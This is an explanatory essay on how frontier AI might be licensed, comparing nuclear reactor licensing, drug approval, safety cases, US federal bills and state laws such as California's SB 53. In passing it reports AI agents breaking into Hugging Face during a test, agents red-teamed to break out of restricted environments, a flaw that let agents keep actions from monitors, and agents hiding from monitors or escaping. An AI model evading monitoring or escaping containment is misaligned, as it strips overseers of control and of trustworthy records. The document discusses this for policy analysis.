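The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to run a power reactor without a federal licence. In March 2008 Southern Nuclear asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to build and operate two more reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The burden of proof was on the company, which had to show that the design, the site, the staff and the emergency plans met the commission's rules.

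Much of an application like this deals with design-basis accidents, which the plant must be able to survive even though they will probably never happen. In one, engineers assume that the largest cooling-water pipe suddenly breaks completely and that a piece of safety equipment fails at the same time, then calculate how hot the fuel would get. For ordinary American reactors, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius), because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and turns brittle. If the calculated temperature is above the limit, the applicant has to change the design.

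Some calculations will be wrong, so the rules also require several layers of defence. The metal tubes hold the radioactive material in. If they split, the steel vessel and its pipes should contain it, and if those leak, the containment building around them should. Local officials have emergency plans for people living within about ten miles. The Vogtle design can also cool itself for 72 hours without mains power or any action by the operators.

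The commission granted the licence in February 2012 by four votes to one. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against it because he wanted a binding promise that the company would make the changes recommended after the Fukushima disaster.

Southern Nuclear still couldn't start the reactors. For the first one, it had to complete 398 inspections, tests and analyses to show that it had built what it had described. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that workers had run some safety cables too close to other cables, so a fault in one might have damaged another. The commission allowed the company to load fuel in August 2022, and the reactor began commercial operation in July 2023, more than fifteen years after the application.

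The commission's inspectors now have offices at the plant and can walk into the control room unannounced. The commission can also order a plant to shut down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors there stayed shut for about two years.

### What the one-in-10,000 figure means

People who want a numerical limit on AI risk often cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of running a reactor, though this benchmark is not a legal limit. Core damage means that the fuel has overheated badly enough to start breaking down. With about 95 American reactors, the benchmark works out to roughly one such accident a century.

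It grew out of a policy statement on safety goals that the commission published in 1986. Under that statement, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of death from all other accidents. Their risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Commission staff have put the average American's chance of dying in an accident at about five in 10,000 a year, which makes the first limit about five in 10 million a year.

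These are goals for the commission's own work, so a company can't get a licence just by showing that it meets them. The core-damage figure followed in 1990 as a subsidiary goal, partly because engineers can estimate damage to fuel more easily than deaths in the surrounding towns. Staff use it to judge, for example, whether a proposed change to a plant would add much risk. Most of the legally binding requirements are like those for Vogtle's fuel tubes and cables.

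Reactor licensing is a weak precedent for licensing AI on the basis of a single probability. American officials licensed reactors for about three decades before they adopted numerical safety goals. An AI authority would also need something like the 2,200-degree rule, which limits a quantity that engineers can calculate and that well-understood science connects to an accident.

### The British safety case

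British nuclear operators need a licence too, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation writes fewer detailed technical rules and has the operator present a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Even an operator that has followed every standard or run the best available tests must explain why that makes the plant safe enough.

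The operator must also reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". British courts have read this to mean that an operator can refuse a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a backup generator would cost £3 million and prevent harm worth £1 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator might still have to buy it. If it cost £50 million, the operator could probably refuse. In a prosecution, the operator has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more.

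Buhl and colleagues trace safety cases to accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, after which people doubted that companies following fixed design rules were really thinking about safety. They report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

In one of the worst safety-case failures, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer whose earlier models caused no disasters could easily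 reason the same way.

### What makes reactors easier to license

Both countries' systems depend on facts about reactors that owe little to the skill of whoever wrote the rules.

| Condition | Power reactors | Frontier models | Hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few sites | Fewer than 60 in the United States | A few companies train the most capable models, but copies can run almost anywhere | Many vendors and thousands of employers |
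| Controlled material | Enriched uranium, which governments track closely | Advanced chips, which are costly but have many other uses | Ordinary computers and old job applications |
| Slow-changing designs | A plant may run for 60 years | New versions appear within months | A vendor can update its tool overnight |
| Known science | Engineers can calculate how fuel heats and metal fails | Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do | Auditors can measure selection rates, though people disagree about which gaps are unfair |
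| Public expertise | The NRC has had close to 3,000 staff and can call on national laboratories | Government testers are few, and most experts work for developers | Employment agencies know discrimination law but have few software testers |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in its small number of sites. An authority could send resident inspectors to every company that trains the most capable models, and it would need only a few of them. It could also track the chips. Hatz describes proposals to control computing hardware much as governments control uranium, but she also reports two problems with the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and a trained model, unlike a reactor, is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

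The gap in scientific knowledge is more serious. An engineer who doubts the calculation for a broken pipe can repeat it or build a test rig, but there is no equivalent calculation to check whether a model will obey its instructions next month with a new set of software tools.

Hiring tools are harder to license because there are more of them, but somewhat easier to measure. If 3,000 products each took an examiner three months to review, one round of licensing would take 750 years of work. Examiners could calculate impact ratios well enough, but only for the jobs they tested, and an employer might use the tool for others. Licensing is most attractive where correction would come too late, but a fault missed in a hiring tool would do its damage over months or years, which usually leaves time to find it and order a correction.

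### Drug approval and safety cases for AI

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 colleagues, some of them at AI companies, published an influential proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread easily. They wanted standards for testing and safeguards, ways for officials to see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. One option was to require a license to release a model, and possibly to train one. They also warned that companies might capture the regulator and that licensing could hold back innovation.

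Others have used the regulation of medicines, rather than reactors, as a model. An American drug company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plans before it first tests a new drug on people, and can normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The company runs small trials to look for dangerous side effects and larger ones to find out whether the drug works. The FDA then approves the drug for particular uses or rejects it. One advantage is that companies produce evidence that otherwise wouldn't exist, because they can't sell the drug without it.

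Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They find several places where simply copying this kind of regulation would fit AI badly.

Regulators would have trouble defining the product, because a customer can retrain a model or connect it to a bank account, whereas a pill contains the same molecule in every pharmacy. The harms are also so uncertain that nobody knows which experiments would reveal them. Many companies may contribute to the finished system, and its risks can spread beyond the user, while most drug side effects harm the patient.

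A trial before general release could miss serious misuse that is rare among customers. Suppose a developer first gives its cyber-capable model to 5,000 randomly chosen customers. If one customer in a million would use it for a serious attack, the chance that the trial includes at least one such customer is about 0.5 per cent, but there would be about 100 of them among 100 million customers. A drug trial of the same size would probably detect a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000. Testers could hire people to play the attacker, but they would be testing only the attacks they thought of.

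Carpenter and Ezell think better tests, and experience with lighter forms of regulation, could solve some of these problems, so they don't rule out approval. If that is right, lawmakers could reasonably start by requiring tests and give an authority the power to refuse approval later, once it knows what the results mean.

A safety case is more flexible than a fixed set of trials, because the developer chooses the argument that suits its model. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an imaginary model, with the objective of keeping the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million. The developer argues that the model can't cause such an event even if it tries, and supports this with test results and reports by outsiders who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The case also allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model. Once improvements exceed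 that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

The method in this sketch is attractive because it puts every assumption in writing, where a reviewer can challenge it. Its main weakness is that no set of test scores can by itself establish a chance as small as one in 10 million, and the developer would have to drop the argument that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe once the model became capable of it. The developer would then have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

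A safety case also applies only to the conditions it describes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument about deployment "in a given context". If a developer argues that its model is safe because it has no internet access, the argument no longer holds once somebody gives the model a browser.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, soon after pausing training of its most capable models. It said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training rewards its successes.) OpenAI called full safety cases a goal to work towards and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

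Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case and each could veto the training run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. Their performance reviews would take into account the safety case and how they handled any incidents. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI also wants developers to keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and do not address when a finished model is safe to release.

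The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure that the guidelines would be enough, but thought that following them fully would put developers "miles ahead of where we are today". The guidelines are stricter than a promise to test carefully, because they let a single manager veto a run that everyone else wants, a power Boeing's safety engineers lacked.

But all of these managers work for OpenAI. The company resumed frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it cut off internet access, had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. These precautions may have been excellent, but no outside authority had to agree that they were sufficient, whereas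 the NRC had to agree before anyone loaded fuel at Vogtle.

Outside reviewers can find things that insiders miss. In October METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. The reviewers found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, which a resident inspector could have asked to see.

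By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that responsible developers should train frontier models without live internet access. An authority could quite easily adopt a rule against live internet access during training, because an inspector can check a network connection without understanding how the model thinks.

### Bills in Congress

In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, outlined a law under which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for some high-risk uses. They used the word "licence" in roughly the sense it has in nuclear regulation.

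Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced two years later, is narrower. Companies could release the most advanced systems only if they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They would have to hand over information and materials for testing, or pay at least $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't require systems to pass. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent regime, which could include licensing.

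Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill with another approach, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in early September. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on 3 August, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

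The FRONTIER Act's filing requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A large developer would have to file a statement and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it because a model is unsafe.

The bill would license the inspectors instead. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation approved by the Department of Commerce. The verifier's staff would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so the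 verifier would face all the problems of measuring both.

A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed fell short, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a better incentive than Gujarat's auditors originally had, though the developer would still hire its own verifier. The developer could also release a model without waiting for a favourable report.

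To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order. It could cover development, release or internal use, but only if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million a day, or ten years in prison if the violation was wilful. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the provisional order.

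The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capabilities. Under reactor-style licensing, a developer that couldn't rule out an unacceptable danger would have to wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could probably carry on, because an official who can't rule out a catastrophe hasn't shown that one is imminent.

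Sponsors of such a bill can defend that choice on the grounds that an official who could stop any product on suspicion alone would have enormous power over a large industry, and might use it against companies that had offended the president. But requiring more than suspicion means the emergency power would work best for dangers that had already become obvious.

Two other provisions would make stricter licensing harder. Officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so the bill would not cover a dangerous model that needed less computation. States could not impose new duties on developers in this area, so they could not require approval before training or release. When an earlier draft circulated, the Republican congressman Chip Roy called federal preemption, the overriding of state law, a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan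 AI regulation bill*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt" and urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### What would count as passing?

Even a perfectly independent authority would need to know what to look for. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry set limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it does on the applicant for a reactor licence.

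OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure progress towards the limits. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance every time has a perplexity of 4. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. They also don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason in steps. Outsiders couldn't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they came from the company's internal code.

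The temperature of a fuel tube is a useful measure of danger because engineers know at what temperature the metal fails. Even a perfect measure of perplexity wouldn't show how dangerous a model is, because nobody knows at what perplexity it can escape its developer's control. OpenAI's first limit would therefore depend on whether people can still monitor the model, which is more directly related to the danger but harder to quantify. The proposal leaves open who would enforce any of this.

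Supporters of licensing can reply that nuclear regulators also began without settled tests. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American officials licensed reactors largely on expert judgement, and relied on strong containment buildings and distance from cities. They did not have general design criteria until 1971. An AI authority could begin with crude precautions, such as isolated networks and limited numbers of users, and relax them as it learned. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

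This reply seems right about the early years, but it depends on the precautions working. Isolating an AI agent is less reliable than building a reactor fifty miles from a city, because an agent that finds a gap in its network could end up anywhere. A new authority might also approve a long document because nobody could say what was wrong with it, as the Nimrod's reviewers did.

### Who gains from a licence?

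The nuclear industry itself provides the usual cautionary example of regulatory capture. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s it commissioned a new estimate of the worst possible reactor accident, which suggested that as many as 45,000 people could die. The commission didn't publish the findings until 1973. The following year Congress voted to abolish it, and the NRC took over its regulatory work.

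Separating the two jobs helped but didn't solve everything. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the staff let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. The commission's inspector general concluded that staff had let the plant keep running largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

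Both recent federal bills would put AI licensing under a department with other interests. The Department of Energy builds supercomputers and uses AI for research, and the Department of Commerce exists largely to help American business. An independent agency would avoid the most obvious conflict, though it would still have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulated.

Licensing can also protect those companies from competitors. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its application for NRC approval of a small reactor design. If an AI licence cost $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. This makes some people suspicious when large developers ask for regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, and Lehane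 (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. If officials adopted its standards, competitors would have to meet requirements written by the leading companies.

A company may be right about the danger even if the rule it asks for would benefit it. OpenAI argues that common standards would let careful developers slow down without losing ground to careless ones, and its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Congress could better address the suspicion of self-interest through the details of the law. It could charge fees in proportion to revenue, pay for public testing laboratories, exempt models well below the frontier and keep company employees off the panel that approves the standards.

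### Delay, copies and foreign models

NuScale applied for approval of its reactor design at the end of 2016, and the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved it in 2020. If an AI developer had to wait that long, its model would be outdated before it could be sold. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi points out.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a model would help doctors save 200 people a month, but has a one-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000. The expected loss from the attack is ten lives, while a three-month review would mean 600 people are not saved. If the chance of the attack were one in ten, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives, and a review that reliably prevented the attack would be worthwhile. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about which example is closer to the truth.

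An authority could reduce the delay by starting its review during training and working to a deadline. It could also allow limited use first, as the FDA does with clinical trials. But a deadline is useful only if the authority can still refuse a license when the time runs out. If missing the deadline counts as approval, an understaffed authority will license models it hasn't examined.

Copies are harder to deal with. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and then run or alter. An authority can require a licence before publication, but revoking it afterwards won't remove the files from a criminal's laptop. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover altered versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted with them, not an unknown person who had already downloaded a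 copy.

Foreign developers could also publish models that an American authority would have refused to license. Congress could keep these models out of American data centres and app stores, but an attacker could get them elsewhere. OpenAI says international discussions should cover both open and closed models. That would raise the verification problems described in the treaty literature, which domestic licensing otherwise avoids.

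Defenders of licensing answer that even a partial barrier gives people time to prepare. If open-weight models match the best licensed ones after nine months, hospitals have nine months to repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. The benefit depends on the gap lasting that long and on hospitals using the time to make repairs. A licence would also be more effective against accidents during training, such as the Hugging Face break-in, than against such attacks, because the authority would only have to oversee the developer and its computers.

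### The fight over America's reactor rules

The nuclear system that AI reformers want to copy has been changing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. He told it to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. He also told it to weigh the benefits of nuclear power when it considers safety.

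Supporters say the commission had become so cautious that it made the country less safe. Not building a reactor avoids the risk of a meltdown, but the coal or gas plant that runs in its place pollutes the air every day. They can point to TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming. The commission's staff finished its safety review in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27. In Britain, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton similarly reported in 2025 that overly cautious regulation had helped to make the country the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants.

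Critics think the reforms sacrifice safety for speed. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the commission had rushed the TerraPower review, and criticized the design for lacking a conventional containment building. A large study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, published in 2023, found that the risk of dying from cancer rose with radiation dose even at low levels. This supports the assumption about low doses, which Trump wanted the commission to reconsider.

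They also worry about the commission's independence. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair, has warned that political control of the commission could lead it to approve unsafe reactors. An AI authority would be easier to pressure, because it would have no equivalent of a fuel-temperature limit to cite when a president wanted a model approved quickly.

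## What happens when one law combines several models?

No American law requires a developer to get a licence like the Vogtle nuclear plant's before it trains or releases a frontier model. Legislators have instead combined pieces of the other four regulatory models, often without saying what each piece is for. A company can make one part of such a law less useful by fully complying with another.

### One assessment, three readers

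Kaminski uses the impact assessment as her example, because AI laws contain at least three versions of it. The first comes from the environmental impact statement and is meant to start a public debate. The second is what she calls a watered-down form of centralised licensing, in which a company assesses its own system but answers to a regulator. The third comes from enterprise risk management, and managers use it to run the company.

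Suppose a city wants to buy the hiring tool. The three versions would look quite different.

| | Public document | Substitute for a licence | Internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Once, before the city buys | Before sale, then after major changes | With every new version |
| Audience | Applicants, unions, journalists | The regulator | The head of product and internal auditors |
| Content | A plain description, likely effects on applicants, and alternatives such as human reviewers | Evidence that the tool meets each legal duty | Test results, open questions, and who must fix each problem |
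| Effect of a bad result | Protests, or a vote not to buy | An order to fix the tool or stop selling it | A delayed update |

A vendor that has to satisfy all three audiences will be tempted to write a single document for them. If its lawyers then soften an awkward finding about older applicants before the regulator and the public read it, the engineers lose the information they need to fix the tool.

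The term "impact assessment" doesn't show which version of the document a law requires. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. A company must consult the regulator if it can't reduce a high risk, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment. Kaminski thinks many of the recurring complaints about AI laws come from mismatches like this, where campaigners want a public document but lawmakers have asked for a management tool.

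### SB 53, piece by piece

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly. In September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025) notes that the law left out the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

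The core of SB 53 comes from enterprise risk management. The law, reprinted in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, protection against theft, and risks from models used only internally. But it only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, so a developer could cover all ten and still set its thresholds very high. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that dropped a promise to pause would therefore have to explain why, but the law gives the state no power to reject the explanation.

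The transparency report comes from the public accountability model. When a large developer releases a new AI model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. There is no public comment period, and the company may publish the report on the day of release, too late for readers to influence the decision. It can also remove trade secrets and security details from the report, as long as it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

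Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

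The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model, or having its trained parameters stolen, counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could dispute whether that last condition was met, because the agents were taking part in a test of hacking rather than deception.

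Risk tiers appear mainly in the rules on which companies the law covers. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, and other developers have none. The quantitative model contributes the thresholds for deaths and damage in the definition of catastrophic risk, but no limit on its probability.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the fine.

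### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York legislators amended their RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template, including California's definitions and thresholds.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
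|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

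The Illinois deadlines come from a summary by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments. In all three states, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of an incident or has reason to think one has happened. A shorter deadline would therefore not have made OpenAI realise any sooner that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Another weakness, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), is that state laws require a report but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could report an escaped agent on time after routinely deleting the logs that showed where it had been.

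Audits are the main innovation in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other laws has an equivalent. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor must check whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The developer must also publish a summary.

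This makes it harder for a developer to publish a good framework and ignore it. It will catch a framework that promises too little only if auditors treat a weak promise as a "material gap". The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Developers who sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those who refuse, as Meta did, have to show it some other way.

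A signatory starts by identifying systemic risks. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory then tests the model, builds risk models that trace how the harm might happen, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The estimate can be a number, a score or a description in words.

The most distinctive step is the acceptance decision. The developer defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and states in advance which are acceptable, with a safety margin because tests can be wrong. For the cyber-capable model, the developer might decide that completing half of a set of simulated hospital attacks is unacceptable and set the working limit at 30 per cent. If the model completes 35 per cent, the developer has promised not to go ahead with development, release or use until it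 has reduced the risk.

SB 53 has no such rule. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but doesn't specify when the developer must withhold it. The Code does, but the company still sets the limit, so it could choose 60 per cent instead of 30. The Commission's AI Office would then have to judge whether that limit was reasonable.

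The Code also gives more information to the regulator and less to the public. The AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model, usually before release. Signatories have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face break-in would fit that category much more easily than it fits California's definition.

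### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that shaped SB 53, calls its approach "trust but verify." In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting that approach into practice.

Singer and colleagues begin with what they call an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act now, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, while government bodies check their claims. After three years of frameworks and incident reports, legislators should be able to write better rules than they could have written in 2025 without that evidence.

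Singer and colleagues write that officials now have to decide which companies to cover, which gets harder as smaller developers catch up, and how detailed the frameworks should be. Vague promises are hard to enforce, and very detailed ones may be out of date within months. Officials also need a way to sort incident reports. An office that receives 400 reports of agents ignoring instructions has to find the two that show an agent hiding from its monitors, ideally on the day they arrive.

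The guide adds that California must build its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and might advance very quickly.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is persuasive for a first law, but SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services can read what companies send, but the law doesn't authorise it to enter a laboratory, run its own tests or order a company to hire a tester. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but first needs a reason to suspect that it is false. Because the law defines an incident narrowly, officials may also never receive the evidence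 that the law was supposed to generate.

Verification will also require staff, and the state is recruiting from the same small group of people as the companies it has to check. Since working on the Carnegie guide, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

### Buying regulation from a private company

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) suggest a way around what they see as governments' lack of the knowledge needed to write detailed rules for AI. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was also working with OpenAI at the time, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They don't want to leave the rules to industry standards committees either. A committee of engineers can decide how thick a boiler wall should be, but it has no special authority to decide what counts as unfair hiring.

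Under their proposal, the government would set the outcome, which for self-driving cars might be a maximum accident rate. Private regulators would apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it, and every car company would have to hire one. Each regulator would write its own rules, monitor its clients and fine those that broke the rules. It might also invent something better than a rule book, such as software that uses data from the cars to detect dangerous driving before a crash.

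Car companies could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete on price and efficiency. They aren't supposed to compete by being lenient, because a regulator whose clients missed the government's target would lose its licence.

That safeguard works only if the government can see whether the target has been met. It can count car crashes and measure a hiring tool's selection rates, but catastrophes may be too rare to show whether a regulator is meeting its target. Suppose the target is a chance of disaster below one in 1,000 per developer per year, and a lax private regulator with five clients lets the chance rise to one in 100. It would still have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. During that time it would look as safe as its competitors and would probably be cheaper. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every situation,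 and this looks like one where the government would have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results.

California has adopted part of the idea. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises. From 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to audit an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who show the state that they know how to assess AI risks.

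Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, whereas Hadfield and Clark's model depends on such a requirement. The state also doesn't set an outcome for developers to achieve, and the verifiers can't fine anyone. A developer's main incentive to get an audit is that a court may consider it if someone sues over harm from the developer's model. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This may encourage careful companies to order audits, but a company that expects a bad report has a reason not to.

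California may adopt stricter rules. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from a group of advisers that included Hadfield. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. The baseline standards and independent testing would bring California much closer to a regulatory market. The shutdown power fits the centralised control model and revives an idea that Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

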